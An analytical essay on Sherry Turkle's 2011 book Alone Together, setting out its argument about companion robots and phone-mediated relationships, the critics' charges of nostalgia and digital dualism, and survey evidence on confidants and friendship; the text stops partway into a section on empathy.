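# Sherry Turkle's Alone Together (2011): its argument, its critics and how its claims have held up

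## The book and its argument, step by step

Basic Books published *Alone Together*, by Sherry Turkle, in January 2011, with the subtitle *Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other*. Turkle is a licensed clinical psychologist with a Harvard doctorate in sociology and personality psychology. She has worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since the mid-1970s and founded its Initiative on Technology and Self. Her book covers two subjects that most readers in 2011 would have considered separate: robots built as companions, and life on phones and social networks. Turkle treats both as cases of people accepting a substitute for someone else's company and then getting used to it. In a passage quoted in an American Scientist review, she describes her subject as "how we are changed as technology offers us substitutes for connecting" face to face.

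### From *The Second Self* to a "book of repentance"

The book is the last of a trilogy. Turkle came to MIT to study how ideas about computing pass from seminar rooms into popular culture, as psychoanalytic ideas had done before. Within weeks she was more interested in how strongly people there felt about their machines, as she recalled in McNally's interview *Alone Together* (2011). *The Second Self* (1984) grew out of that interest and is about one person alone with one machine. Its title comes from a thirteen-year-old girl who told her that programming puts "a little piece of your mind" into the computer's mind. *Life on the Screen* (1995) is about the early internet, especially MUDs, shared virtual worlds where players invented characters and lived through them. Turkle mostly liked what she saw there, because people could try out sides of themselves that had no outlet elsewhere, and the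 reflective ones learned something useful from it.

Turkle says she then got two things wrong. She had pictured people sitting down at a computer, trying out an identity and getting up, with "a firewall of sorts" between that and the rest of their lives. In the summer of 1996 she met seven young researchers at MIT who carried computers in backpacks and keyboards in their pockets, wore displays clipped to their glasses, and called themselves cyborgs. She writes in *Alone Together* that within about a decade smartphones had put nearly everyone in the same position (pp. 151–152).

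She had also overlooked the sociable robot, a machine built for people to relate to as a companion. In 1995, after writing *Life on the Screen*, she visited the laboratory of the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks and met Cog, a robot that followed people's movements and looked them in the eye. She noticed that she was competing with another visitor for its attention. According to WBUR's *MIT Professor Calls For Facing The True Costs Of Technology* (2011), her doubts began with robots, as she watched children and old people play with them. She later extended those doubts to online life.

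Turkle called *Alone Together* "a book of repentance". A year later, in Nolan and Turkle's *A Conversation with Sherry Turkle* (2012), she thought the phrase "probably on the strong side", since she had already worried in both earlier books about people getting stuck in simulated worlds. The sociologist Giovanna Mascheroni, in *Turkle, S. (1997). Life on the screen* (2025), finds the contrast between the books "more apparent than substantial". She argues that Turkle still treats digital life as separate from the rest of life and technology as acting on people in one direction. This seems a fair criticism of Turkle's approach, which changed much less than her verdict on technology.

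### How she worked

The book draws on fifteen years of study and interviews with more than 450 people, according to *Alone Together*, a review in The Aquila Report. Turkle calls her method "intimate ethnography", in which she watches people in their own surroundings and then sits with them for hours to work out what things mean to them. She and her assistants took robots into nursing homes and private houses and left some there for weeks or months. For the chapters on phones, she talked to high-school students, parents, lawyers and consultants. She told McNally that she tells a story only when she has many others like it. Readers have to take those other stories on trust, which is one of the points critics later raised.

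Turkle told Nolan that for each robot she studied, she ran a parallel study of children and dolls. A girl who feels guilty about breaking her mother's china will put her Barbie in detention. Because the doll is inert, the girl can project whatever is on her mind onto it. A robot can start the exchange itself, and the child then has to deal with what looks like another party. Turkle calls this a move from projection to engagement, and it is her main reason for thinking that sociable robots are something new.

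Turkle interprets her interviews psychoanalytically. In this tradition, a symptom "solves" a problem without addressing it, and she reads the wish for a robot companion as a symptom of disappointment with people (pp. 282–283). The same training makes her slow to accept that a common habit is healthy. She writes that twenty years earlier, she would have thought a college student who called her mother fifteen times a day had trouble with separation. Such a student is no longer unusual, but the behaviour may still express the old problem (p. 178). A survey showing that a habit is widespread and that people are happy with it would therefore do little to change her mind.

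Part One is titled "The Robotic Moment: In Solitude, New Intimacies" and Part Two "Networked: In Intimacy, New Solitudes". In *Does This Technology Serve Human Purposes?*, Turkle explained to Jenkins (2011) that with robots people are alone and feel a new intimacy, while on the network they are together and feel a new solitude. She put the robots first because phones had arrived without anyone stopping to discuss them, and there was still time to discuss robots.

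Turkle uses "the robotic moment" to mean that people are emotionally and philosophically ready to accept companion robots, not that such robots are common (p. 9). She had already seen this readiness in children looking at a live Galapagos turtle, as she describes in the London Review of Books (2006). When she asked whether visitors should be told if a robot took the turtle's place, several children saw no real need. Her argument therefore depends, she writes, on "the kind of people we are becoming" (p. 108) rather than on how good the machines are or will become.

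### The five premises

Turkle never sets her argument out as a list. She tells it through people, and the steps lie scattered over nearly two hundred pages. Put in order, they are:

1. People become attached to machines that ask for care or seem to respond to them (pp. 105, 112, 116, 281).
2. Such machines perform care and have none (pp. 107, 123–124, 282).
3. Constant connection lets people control how much of one another they take in (pp. 157, 160, 283).
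4. Each habit, with machines and with people online, prepares people for the other (pp. 154, 168).
5. A substitute that people first judge better than nothing comes to seem simply better (p. 160).

The conclusion is that reduced relationships become what people expect and want (p. 295).

One of Turkle's good examples of attachment is a case that loneliness or confusion can't easily explain. The roboticist Cory Kidd built a diet-coach robot, about two feet high with a simple face, and left it in dieters' homes for six weeks. Turkle retells his visits to a sceptical professor named Gordon (pp. 114–115), who at first wedged the robot behind his couch. At the end of the six weeks, Gordon scolded Kidd for a questionnaire that asked whether the system was "sincere", because he thought such words made no sense for a machine. He then admitted that he had named the robot Ingrid and moved it to his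 bedroom so that they could talk in private. Turkle explains that people feel wanted when something asks them to take care of it (p. 105), and that a robot that simulates listening meets a wish to be heard (p. 116).

Knowing that a robot is a machine seems to offer little protection against its appeal. In Turkle's study with the roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati, the team took the artificial intelligence out of a robot to show children that it was only a program. Turkle told McNally, without giving figures, that the enchantment returned once the robot looked them in the eye again.

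The claim that machines only perform care is harder to define precisely. At a 2005 symposium on "caring machines", Turkle asked whether the title presupposed that machines can care. A physician replied that a machine that cuts your toenails is a caring computer, and so is one that talks with you when you are lonely: "Same thing" (p. 106). Turkle thinks these are very different. Anyone or anything can take care *of* a person, but only someone who minds what happens can care *about* a person.

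Turkle's colleagues objected that people put on performances for each other too. She answered that people can pretend to care because they are able to care, and robots are not (p. 124). Breazeal argued that robots will have emotions of their own kind, as cats have cat emotions. Turkle replied that putting the emotions in a separate category doesn't make them authentic (p. 287). Brooks suggested that human sadness is also just a number, an amount of certain chemicals in the brain. Turkle responded that human "numbers" come out of a body and a childhood (pp. 286–287). This is her weakest reply, because it doesn't show that feeling requires either one. She may have sensed this, because she then set the dispute aside and asked what kind of relationships people want to have with machines.

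The half of the book on networks centers on control. Turkle writes that the dream is to be "never alone but always in control" (p. 157). The book's opening pages, which AlterNet reprinted, describe a thirteen-year-old, whom Turkle calls a modern Goldilocks, who hates the phone and likes texting because it keeps people at the right distance. They also describe Ellen, who calls her grandmother on Skype for an hour twice a week and does email throughout, keeping her hands out of view. Ellen is in touch far more than she used to be, but she pays little attention and feels guilty about it.

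Some of the other interviews don't fit the idea of "control" well, though. Julia, sixteen, texts her friends as soon as a feeling starts and can't calm down until one of them answers (pp. 175–176). She can choose whom to text but has much less control over her need to do it. She is an example of what Turkle calls the tethered self, a person who is always reachable and comes to rely on it.

### The link between robots and networks

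Turkle connects the arguments of *Alone Together* about robots and the network by claiming that each prepares people for the other. On page 154 she writes that children who grow up fond of sociable robots are prepared for the "relationships with less" that the network offers, in which less is asked and given than in a full human relationship, and that the network prepares people to accept the same from robots. On page 168 she adds that with robots "we imagine objects as people," while online people invent ways of being together that turn one another into something close to objects. A college junior tells her, of the crowd reachable on the internet, "I stop seeing them as individuals, really."

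But two habits can resemble each other without either one leading to the other. *Alone Together* suggests two ways that one could lead to the other. The first is habituation. In Turkle's psychoanalytic terms, a fragile self can handle only the parts of people it has a use for, and it can get those from a custom-made robot or by working through a contact list until somebody picks up (p. 177). The second is disappointment. People who meet with cruelty and criticism online may turn to a robot because it "will always be on our side" (p. 283).

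If habituation is at work, busy and contented users of social networks should take to companion machines, whereas if disappointment is the cause, it should be people who feel hurt or let down. Turkle doesn't choose between these explanations, and she calls the connection a "tentative symbiosis" (p. 154).

Turkle's last premise is that people gradually come to prefer what they first accepted as a substitute. At first, emails and Facebook messages are "thin gruel", acceptable when the alternative is hardly hearing from someone (p. 160). Then people come to enjoy having contact only when they want it, and eventually some describe life on Facebook as better than anything they have known. Turkle finds the same progression with robots. In a passage that The Aquila Report quotes, a woman with a robotic dog calls it better than a real one, which might die suddenly or "betray you" (p. 10).

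Turkle is more certain of where this ends in the introduction than in the conclusion. In the introduction, she writes that simplified relationships stop being a source of complaint and become "what we want". In the conclusion, she makes a claim that is easier to defend, that they "may become what we expect, even desire", and only if people keep putting convenience and control first (p. 295).

### Pete, who has a wife and a "wife"

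Pete is forty-six, lives near Boston and is unhappy in his marriage. On an autumn Sunday Turkle meets him at a playground, where he is dividing his attention between his two children, aged four and six, and his iPhone (pp. 159–161). The phone connects him to Second Life, a virtual world in which users build an avatar, furnish a house and lead a social life. Pete's avatar is a muscular young man called Rolo. More than a year earlier Rolo "married" Jade, a pixie with spiky blonde hair, in an elaborate ceremony. Pete has never met the person who runs Jade and doesn't want to. He concedes that the person might be a man but says, "I don't want to go there."

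Most days he logs on before work. He and Jade type to each other about sex and gossip, and about money and his cholesterol, which his actual wife, Alison, finds too frightening to discuss. He controls what he takes from the relationship, accepting Jade's sympathy and ignoring everything else about whoever is typing.

The link to robots is less direct, because no robot appears in the story. Still, if Pete doesn't care who is behind Jade, it is hard to say what in the arrangement requires a person. But not everyone who loves an avatar is as indifferent as Pete. Turkle told Nolan about another Second Life user, a man with an elephant avatar, who spent hours every week counselling a young Frenchwoman who said she was suicidal. He was badly upset when the thought came up that she might be an eighty-year-old man in Miami, because he needed her to be a real woman.

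Pete is a case of complete substitution. Second Life gives him "a better relationship than I have in real life", and it is his "preferred way of being with people". His account can't establish whether his disappointment with his marriage came before his relationship with Jade. He says it did, and he believes Jade is the reason he can stay married. Turkle grants that the relationship resembles an ordinary affair, but it strikes her as new that he conducts it while pushing a swing.

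### Which premises evidence can settle

Four of the five claims are empirical. Researchers can observe whether people attach to responsive machines, provided they stay long enough for the novelty to wear off, and whether people use phones to limit their contact with each other. The claims about preparation and drift are harder to test because they describe change over time. Interviewing people once isn't enough, however many are interviewed. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to see whether those who start with the substitute end up wanting less from friends and family.

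The claim that machines perform care without having any is of a different sort. It belongs partly to the philosophy of mind, but Turkle's argument depends on its moral part, that performed care is not good enough even for someone it comforts. Her own graduate students watched her recordings and asked why people shouldn't relate to whatever brings them most pleasure (p. 119), a question that no measurement can answer. The word "reduced" in her conclusion is likewise both a description and a judgment. Turkle says openly that she places "high value on relationships of intimacy and authenticity" (p. 6). But as The Society Pages notes, she never systematically defines intimacy or authenticity, so it is not always clear what would count as having less of them.

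### What she recommends

Turkle rejects the language of addiction because she does not want people to give up their phones. The one remedy for addiction is to stop, and since nobody is going to stop, the word only makes people feel hopeless (pp. 293–294). She also writes of "vulnerabilities" rather than "needs" because a need has to be met, whereas a person can become less vulnerable (p. 295).

Turkle calls the attitude she favours realtechnik. It means stepping back from both triumphant and apocalyptic stories about technology, weighing drawbacks as well as benefits, and recognising "the things we hold inviolate" (p. 294). She welcomes machines that fetch medicine or detect a fall (p. 108), but because of what she holds inviolate, she more or less rules out robot companions before weighing their drawbacks and benefits. She thinks it may be fine to play chess with a robot, but not to talk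 with it about family or friends (p. 285). When roboticists ask whether old people should have a robot or nobody, she wants to change the question, and proposes raising elder care above the minimum-wage job it usually is (p. 290).

Turkle is much more relaxed about phones. At a memorial service she describes, several mourners hid their phones behind the printed programme and texted. One of them, a woman in her late sixties, said afterwards that she couldn't stand to sit that long without her phone (p. 295). Turkle's friends shrugged at this, but she proposes a few small rules, which are talking to the colleague down the hall and keeping phones away from dinner, the playground and the car (p. 296). She has some hope that young people will adopt them, since in her interviews it was often the children who told their parents to put the phone away (p. 169).

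## Reviews, influence and the charge of nostalgia

Most reviewers of *Alone Together* in 2011 thought Turkle had asked good questions, but they were less sure she had answered them. Some couldn't see why half the book was about robots.

Tara Brabazon's review in Times Higher Education (2011) is both respectful and impatient. "Turkle is obsessed by robots," she wrote, and she compared people devoted to robots with the woodturning enthusiasts of fifty years earlier. Jim Cullen, in *Review of Sherry Turkle's "Alone Together"*, thought the material might have worked better as two books. He quoted Turkle's warning that chatting with anonymous people may make bots look like good company, and answered "Duh." This is an odd claim to treat as obvious, because it links the two halves of the book and is one of the hardest claims in it to test.

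The psychiatrist Jacqueline Olds, who has co-written a book on loneliness, was much more favourable in American Scientist (2011). She liked the chapters on toys best, and agreed with Turkle that a robot leaves a child less room for make-believe than an ordinary doll does. But she was surprised at how attached the interviewees were to their devices, and thought Turkle had "an uncanny knack" for finding such people. William Kist of the Cleveland Plain Dealer, quoted in The Week's digest of reviews, felt the book left out old friends who had found each other again online, and called it "one-sided and dated".

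The psychologist Tom Stafford wrote the angriest review, *Review of Sherry Turkle's Alone Together* (2011). He admitted that he had read only the introduction and conclusion and skimmed the rest, because he couldn't face reading the evidence. That makes him a poor guide to the middle of the book, but it doesn't affect his main question, which is how anyone could establish that phones and social networks drive people into a new solitude.

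### What interviews can establish

Interviews can support some kinds of claim. One well-observed person, such as Gordon with his diet robot, is enough to show that something happens. Interviews also reveal what a habit means to the person who has it. A phone log would show that Ellen called her grandmother for two hours a week, and she would probably count as a devoted granddaughter in a survey, but Turkle had to talk to her to learn that she did her email during the calls.

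What they can't show, when the author picks which ones to print, is how common a habit is, whether it is spreading, or what causes it. Turkle's assurance that she has many similar stories behind each one she tells is only a little help, because she doesn't report how many people told her something different. Olds's surprise is more damaging here than Stafford's anger. She was on Turkle's side, and if a specialist in loneliness rarely meets people like these, Turkle's printed cases may well come from the far end of the range. (Then again, one psychiatrist's acquaintances are not a sample either.)

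Stafford also worried that people play up to an interviewer who is ready to be shocked. A young woman who tells a visiting professor that she would trade her boyfriend for a robot may not mean it. This is less of a problem where Turkle left robots in people's homes for weeks and watched what they did.

Her evidence on children is also better than her critics allowed. She has been asking children what makes a thing alive since the 1970s, so she can compare their answers over time. Olds reports her finding that the answers have shifted towards whether the object seems capable of "mutual care". For family dinners and teenage friendships, the comparison with earlier decades depends mostly on people's memories, including Turkle's own.

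### The talk, the essay and the next book

Many people met the argument in a shorter form. Turkle gave a TED talk, "Connected but alone?", in 2012, which is where the writer who introduces her in After Babel's *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* first came across her. In April that year the New York Times published her essay *The Flight from Conversation* (2012). She wrote that people have given up conversation for "mere connection", and that little "sips" of online contact don't add up to a real talk. She also proposed that offices try "conversational Thursdays", adding to the book's small rules about phones. Three weeks later she appeared on public radio in The Diane Rehm Show's *Social Media and Loneliness* (2012) with Stephen Marche, who had just written an Atlantic cover story on whether Facebook makes people lonely, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who thought it didn't. A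 textbook publisher later reprinted Turkle's essay with exercises, including one in which students decide whether her tone is concerned, condescending, respectful, rigid or nostalgic.

The essay has little room for people like Julia or Pete, whose stories don't quite fit the argument, and Turkle relies heavily on the word "we". Anne Collier (2012), in *So we're all becoming cyborgs, Dr. Turkle?*, objected to this "undifferentiated mass". She picked out a boy who told Turkle that he would rather ask an artificial intelligence about dating than ask his father. Collier thought it at least as likely that the father was no help. This is a good objection to the essay but a weaker one to the book, where Turkle herself treats the wish for a machine as a sign that people have been disappointing.

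Discussion of *Alone Together* overlooked much of its material on robots. The education writer Audrey Watters put off reading the book until 2015 and was surprised to find that it dealt with artificial intelligence at length. The tweet-length verdicts she had seen from educators were nearly all about social media and had reduced the book to "an anti-technology screed".

*Reclaiming Conversation* (2015) extended the half of *Alone Together* about networked life to friendships, classrooms and offices. After Babel calls it a landmark that came just before public opinion turned against the technology companies. The New York Review of Books reviewer found Turkle "by no means antitechnology" but noticed that she now mixed description with advocacy. In The American Scholar's *We Need to Chat*, Jess Love found the book convincing but had a reservation that also applies to *Alone Together*. She wrote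 that it is hard to judge how far conversation has declined without knowing who is still talking and what people have gained.

In November 2026, Jimmy So reviewed Turkle's new book on chatbots for the New Republic. In *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (2026), he places her beside the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman as a founding thinker about digital life, and writes that much of the current debate on social media and AI happens on "territory she first mapped". He is praising her choice of questions, which Cullen had also praised. Brabazon compared the subject of robots to woodturning, but since 2011 it has become the reason a magazine reviews Turkle.

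### Was the past any better?

Critics have made three separate charges against Turkle, often in the same paragraph, and a critic could be right about one and wrong about another. The historical charge is that people were no closer before they had phones. The causal charge is that she blames technology for the effects of work, money and family life. The conceptual charge is that she never explains what makes intimacy "real", so online life fails her test before she has examined it.

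Stafford objected that "it was ever so". He argued that people used to wonder whether their friends in the pub were true friends, and now they wonder about their friends on Facebook. Brabazon wrote that Turkle was defending a kind of family and friendship that "has never existed". She pointed out that a husband can look at his wife and nod while thinking about Manchester City. The First Things reviewer made a similar objection to Turkle's later book, *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), arguing that the telephone, television and video games had each set off the same fears before the smartphone did.

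Turkle's book and her later remarks give these critics plenty of evidence. In the book, she misses the hopscotch boxes that have vanished and regrets the loss of an "undiluted Paris" (pp. 155–156). Her epilogue is about her mother's letters. Andrew Keen, reviewing the book in Salon (2011), observed that it ends in mourning, with a sermon at a service for the dead. Her 2012 essay recalls that people on the Cape Cod dunes "walked with their heads up" until not too long ago, a passage that mleddy quotes with approval in *Sherry Turkle on the flight from conversation* (2012). In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), she regretted that Huckleberry Finn, "sailing down the Mississippi alone", was no longer the model of adolescence. But in Mark Twain's novel, Huck shares the raft with Jim, who is escaping slavery, and is himself running away from a violent father, a childhood few parents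 would want for their own children.

Turkle also gives evidence against her own argument. In the same pages where she describes an undiluted Paris, she mentions a friend who spent a trip there writing to a boyfriend (p. 156), which suggests that travelers could be mentally absent before they had smartphones.

Watters, who criticizes Turkle in other ways, believes that critics who call Turkle nostalgic misread her. She thinks Turkle's idea of a whole and healthy self comes from psychoanalysis and isn't tied to any period in history. On this reading, losses and traumas have always threatened that self, and computers are one more threat. This fits the way Turkle interprets her interviews, and would explain why she can tell the story about her friend without embarrassment.

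But Watters's reading doesn't support the whole argument. A psychoanalytic standard would let Turkle claim that phones are bad for people whatever life was like in 1960. Her subtitle, however, claims that people now expect less from each other, which requires evidence of what they expected before. *Friendship Does Not Compute*, a review in The New Atlantis, raised another possibility, that the world of computer users had stayed much the same while Turkle's view of it darkened.

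Turkle did notice that what people feel nostalgic for changes, and she titled one chapter "The Nostalgia of the Young". In SuperSummary's summary of the chapter, a twenty-six-year-old copywriter named Robin talks about a friend who once wrote her long emails from Thailand and now just keeps a public blog. Elsewhere in the book, Turkle treats email as one of the poor substitutes. Robin's story fits an argument Stafford could make, that any medium looks warm once a newer one has replaced it. But Turkle could also cite it as an example of the drift she describes, in which people learn to treasure what they used to put up with.

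A related accusation is that Turkle was spreading a technopanic, meaning public alarm about a new technology, usually on behalf of the young, that goes beyond the evidence. Parker Higgins (2012), in *Conversation's just fine, thanks*, compared her essay to the fuss over comic books, Dungeons & Dragons and rock and roll, none of which brought society down. The comparison is a fair warning that such alarms tend to be unfounded, but it is weak evidence that this one is, because Higgins lists only alarms that came to nothing. Cullen compared *Alone Together* to a book on the automobile with chapters about crashes and pollution, and conceded that those harms were "real enough".

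The charge of nostalgia fits Turkle's tone better than her position. She rejects both Luddism and the language of addiction (pp. 293–294). She also doesn't worry only about the young. MIT News's report on the book singled out the teenagers' complaints about their parents.

### Phones, jobs and commutes

Tufekci's reply to Marche and Turkle appeared in The Atlantic in April 2012 as "Social Media's Small, Positive Role in Human Relationships". In the long extract that the P2P Foundation published as *Social Media's Positive Influence on Human Sociality*, she writes that articles like theirs make her want to shout "Look at TV! Look at commutes! Look at suburbs!" She argues that the people Turkle sees on trains with their heads down are in touch with people they care about, and that for most of them the realistic alternative to social media is television, not a stroll on Cape Cod.

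Alan Jacobs (2012) wanted to believe this last point but noted on his blog that television viewing had stayed level or risen. If social media wasn't taking time from television, either it was taking time from something else or, as he suggested, people were using social media while watching television.

Tufekci developed the argument in *The Social Internet* (2013). She wrote that meeting in person takes time and money, and that a phone may be the best way to keep in touch for someone who has moved away for a job or works long hours. She thought that well-off people who call such contact unreal are partly showing off. She also argued that when children resent a parent's beeping phone, the interruption very often comes from an employer, who can now reach staff at dinner.

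Other critics proposed different causes. Olds pointed out that mobile phones spread in the same decades as families with two full-time jobs, in which parents needed to keep track of everyone. Brabazon blamed bad jobs and unemployment, and cited as evidence the haunted eyes of the men on the 5am train from Eastbourne. Stafford blamed advertising. PJ Patella-Rey (2018), writing on the blog Cyborgology, said that insecure work threatened his closeness to his small son far more than any device did. Stafford and Patella-Rey had both criticized Turkle's use of anecdotes, but neither offers better evidence here.

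Turkle isn't the simple determinist that some critics describe. She writes that technology doesn't bring about the change by itself (p. 177), and her remarks on elder care are largely about wages. But she rarely asks how much of what she sees could be explained by long working days. Her introduction, which AlterNet reprinted, suggests why. She writes there that the network suits "the overworked and overscheduled life it makes possible". For Tufekci, the pressure starts with employers and reaches people at home through their phones, while for Turkle the network is what makes such a life possible. Both could be true, but the difference matters most for the remedy, since people whose boss expects an answer can't easily keep phones away from dinner. Watters made a broader version of this complaint when she wondered whether a psychologist's attention to individuals leaves out institutions, and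 whether this is why Turkle's work sometimes "veers towards white middle class anxiety".

The causal charge is also hard to reconcile with the historical one. In a blog post from the same month, *Does Facebook Cause Loneliness?* (2012), Tufekci cited three studies to show that people did have fewer close ties than before, and denied only that the internet was to blame. By 2013 she had become more doubtful about the decline. Still, anyone who blames commuting for lost friendships has to accept that friendships were lost, which Stafford and Brabazon deny. Tufekci also calls television "the ultimate alienation machine", so she must think that at least one earlier panic about a new medium was justified.

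### What counts as real

Patella-Rey found that Turkle's meaning of "authenticity" shifts over the course of *Alone Together*. On page 7 it is the ability to put oneself in another's place, based on shared human experiences such as having a family and knowing loss. On page 271 it is how a person behaves in unplanned conversation, when not performing. Sometimes it seems to mean only contact without a device. He suspected that Turkle was using the word in place of an argument, because once she has called online talk inauthentic, she no longer has to explain what is wrong with it.

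Turkle's definition of authenticity on page 7 clearly excludes robots. A robot has no family and will not die, so it can't draw on the human experiences the definition requires. Whether people should mind this is a separate question. The definition doesn't exclude texting, because two friends who text each other have both been born and both know loss. To criticize texting, Turkle needs another standard, which she takes from the other meanings of "authenticity".

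The sociologist Nathan Jurgenson thinks that she has assumed the standard all along. He coined the term "digital dualism" for the belief that online and offline life are separate, so that time spent in one is time lost to the other. He applied it to Turkle on The Society Pages within an hour of the radio debate. Jurgenson's *Fear of Screens*, a review of *Reclaiming Conversation*, goes further. He argues that Turkle treats physical distance as the only kind of distance. An intimate video call then counts as remote, while a barista's scripted chat with a customer counts as face to face. (Jurgenson was working as a researcher at Snapchat, which doesn't make him wrong.)

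Some of *Alone Together* fits Jurgenson's description exactly. Turkle writes that someone who spends hours a day in a virtual world must be missing from somewhere else, often from family and friends. She also writes that ties formed online are not "the ties that bind", which Stafford thought ridiculous, given how many people have met that way. Other parts of the book don't fit. Turkle had given up her picture of a firewall between the screen and the rest of life long before Jurgenson's criticism, and she is bothered that Pete conducts his Second Life marriage while pushing his child on a swing because this mixes the two too much. She is more at fault for ranking online life below offline life without giving a consistent reason than for keeping them apart.

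Jurgenson and Turkle also disagree about performance. She worries that people online present an edited self, and he replies, citing the sociologist Erving Goffman, that people have always done this everywhere. He is right, but Turkle has a better point that doesn't depend on authenticity. It is hard to experiment with who you are, she writes, "when all rehearsals are archived" (p. 273). Tufekci came to nearly the same conclusion in 2013, finding that social media had made it harder to play with identity because an aunt or a boss might read a joke meant for friends.

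Patella-Rey cites a passage on page 288 as Turkle's account of real intimacy, which means being with people in person, hearing their voices and seeing their faces. The letters from Turkle's mother may be the best test of this standard. They meet none of these conditions, since a letter comes from far away, and its writer can revise it as carefully as any Facebook post. Yet Turkle treasures them, so distance and editing can't be what is wrong with a text message. A lack of attention seems a more likely problem. Ellen's grandmother could see and hear her granddaughter on Skype but still didn't have her attention. Jurgenson, too, lists attention among the kinds of closeness that people can share through a screen.

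If attention is what matters, counting conversations won't settle the dispute. Tufekci more or less granted this in her Atlantic reply. She asked whether there had been a loss in quality, answered "Maybe", and added that no amount of data on how connected people are could refute such a claim. She hardly disagreed with Turkle about robots. In 2012 she thought people "tend to hate talking to bots", and a year later she wrote that leaving old or disabled people in the care of sociable robots would be dehumanizing.

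## Networked life: friendship, solitude and empathy

Turkle's argument includes claims about friends, empathy and loneliness that researchers can check, so Tufekci was rather lenient in granting that data couldn't settle their dispute. Turkle bases these claims partly on interviews with teenagers such as Julia and Brad.

### Julia, Brad and failed solitude

Julia, a sixteen-year-old in *Alone Together*, can't calm down until a friend answers her text. She describes starting to text "even before I get upset", and says she will "pull up my friend... uh, my phone". If nobody replies within about an hour, she texts again to ask whether the friend is mad at her, and then tries someone else (pp. 175–176). Turkle thinks people used to have a feeling and then want to call somebody, whereas Julia needs to contact somebody in order to have the feeling. She gets little practice at having an emotion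 alone and deciding whether to share it.

But Julia has her own reasons for needing an answer. She is estranged from her father, and she couldn't reach her mother on September 11, 2001. Turkle reports both facts and still writes that Julia's symptom "comes close to being a generational style" (p. 176), which is a large generalization to draw from a girl with this history. Turkle also grants that the fully independent self was always something of a fiction, and a rather male one, and that teenagers have long found out what they think by talking (p. 175).

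By contrast, Brad, eighteen, has too large an audience. He worries about whether to list the band Spoon before or after State Radio on his Facebook page, and he hides how much he likes Harry Potter. On a family trip he became interested in the political murals of Belfast, but mentioning them on his profile would be "the kiss of death" (p. 185). People have also recorded his instant messages and passed them on. So he quits Facebook. When he tries to return a few weeks before the interview, he feels "rude" within a day because he can't answer everyone (p. 184). He now wants to see friends in person or phone them, and Turkle wonders who will pick up (p. 186).

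"Loneliness is failed solitude," Turkle writes (p. 288). She means that being alone is a skill, and that people who never learn it feel lonely whenever they are alone. A phone relieves each lonely moment, so its owner practises being alone less, copes worse the next time and reaches for the phone sooner.

This is plausible, but her evidence is thin. In Scientific American's *Social Technologies Are Making Us Less Social*, she says that "every bit of research says people's capacity to be alone is disappearing", and describes watching people take out their phones at stop signs and supermarket checkouts. That shows that they would rather not be bored, but not that they used to be better at being alone. In one of her own examples, the loneliness seems to have come before the constant contact. Leo, a college student far from home and cripplingly lonely, texts and calls his mother up to twenty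 times a day, which he calls a symptom (pp. 178–179).

### Fewer friends, or fewer names?

Turkle writes that "Americans say they have fewer friends than before", and that more and more of them have only family to confide in (p. 280). This closely matches a famous finding in *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006). The paper used the long-running General Social Survey, in which interviewers question a national sample of adults face to face. In both 1985 and 2004, they asked people to name those with whom they had discussed important matters in the past six months.

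| | 1985 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 1,531 | 1,467 |
| Average number of names | 2.94 | 2.08 |
| Average number of relatives | 1.44 | 1.12 |
| Average number of non-relatives | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| Named nobody | 10.0% | 24.6% |

The interviewers had asked people with whom they discussed "important matters", not who their friends were. Fischer, a Berkeley sociologist, later collected the headlines, among them ABC's "Americans Have Fewer Friends, Researchers Say", and Turkle's sentence repeats that claim. McPherson and colleagues were more careful, warning that they might be overestimating the number of isolated people and that respondents understood "important matters" in very different ways, with some citing haircuts.

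Fischer, in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009), argued that the drop probably never happened. After he raised his doubts, the organisation that runs the survey found it had wrongly recorded 41 people as naming nobody. With that corrected and the data weighted, the share naming nobody still rose from 8.1% to 22.6%. But other answers were hard to reconcile with such a rise. In 2002, only 5% of respondents to the same survey had no friend or relative outside home and work they felt close enough to discuss problems with. In 2004, the people who named nobody typically said they kept in touch with about ten friends and relatives. About 15% of those who belonged to four or more types of organisation also named nobody, against under 3% in 1987.

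Fischer suspected that a long run of questions about organisations had tired people before they reached the question about confidants. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin report, in the abstract that Lewis (2013) reprinted in *Buddy system*, that the number of names depended heavily on the interviewer and that some interviewers recorded improbable numbers of isolated people. Lee and Bearman (2017) pointed out that the 2004 interviews took place during a presidential election. The number of names fell sharply around the first debate, when people may have taken "important matters" to mean politics. These explanations can all be partly right. McPherson's team stood by their finding, and *Sociologists debate* (2009) reports that a significant decline remained in their more elaborate models.

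The sociologist Keith Hampton led a new survey to find out whether phones and the internet were to blame. His team telephoned 2,512 adults in the summer of 2008 and, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Isolation and New Technology*, asked the questions about names near the start to avoid fatigue. They concluded that Americans were less isolated than the 2006 paper had suggested, and that people who used mobile phones and the internet had larger and more varied circles of confidants. The second finding counts against Turkle's argument, although sociable people may simply have more use for a phone. Hampton's team also confirmed that the average number of confidants had shrunk by about a third since 1985. The near-tripling of isolation looks like an artefact, but a smaller loss of confidants may be real.

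Americans seem to have been gaining friends while Turkle was doing her interviews. *Social Connectivity in America* (Wang and Wellman, 2010) compared two national surveys of adults aged 25 to 74 and found that the number of friends grew between 2002 and 2007.

Later figures look worse. Daniel Cox's *The State of American Friendship* (2021) reported that 12% of American adults had no close friends, compared with 3% in a 1990 Gallup poll. Pew put the figure at 8% in 2023. Gallup polled by telephone, while the later surveys were online, where people may find it easier to admit to having no friends. Some of the rise may therefore again come from the method.

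The clearest change is that teenagers meet less often. In the late 1970s, more than half of American twelfth-graders got together with friends almost every day, but only 28% did by 2017, according to figures quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Bowling Aloner*. This supports Turkle's argument better than any evidence she had in 2011. However, the figures measure time together, and the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress cautions that many people with few contacts aren't lonely, while many with plenty of contacts are.

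### Empathy fell, then rose

Citing a statistic about students, Turkle writes that young people have reported "a dramatic decline in interest in other people" since 2000, and she says the researchers associate this with online games and social networking (p. 293). Her explanation is that online, you only have to deal with the part of a person that appears in your game or network, and over time you lose the inclination to deal with the rest.

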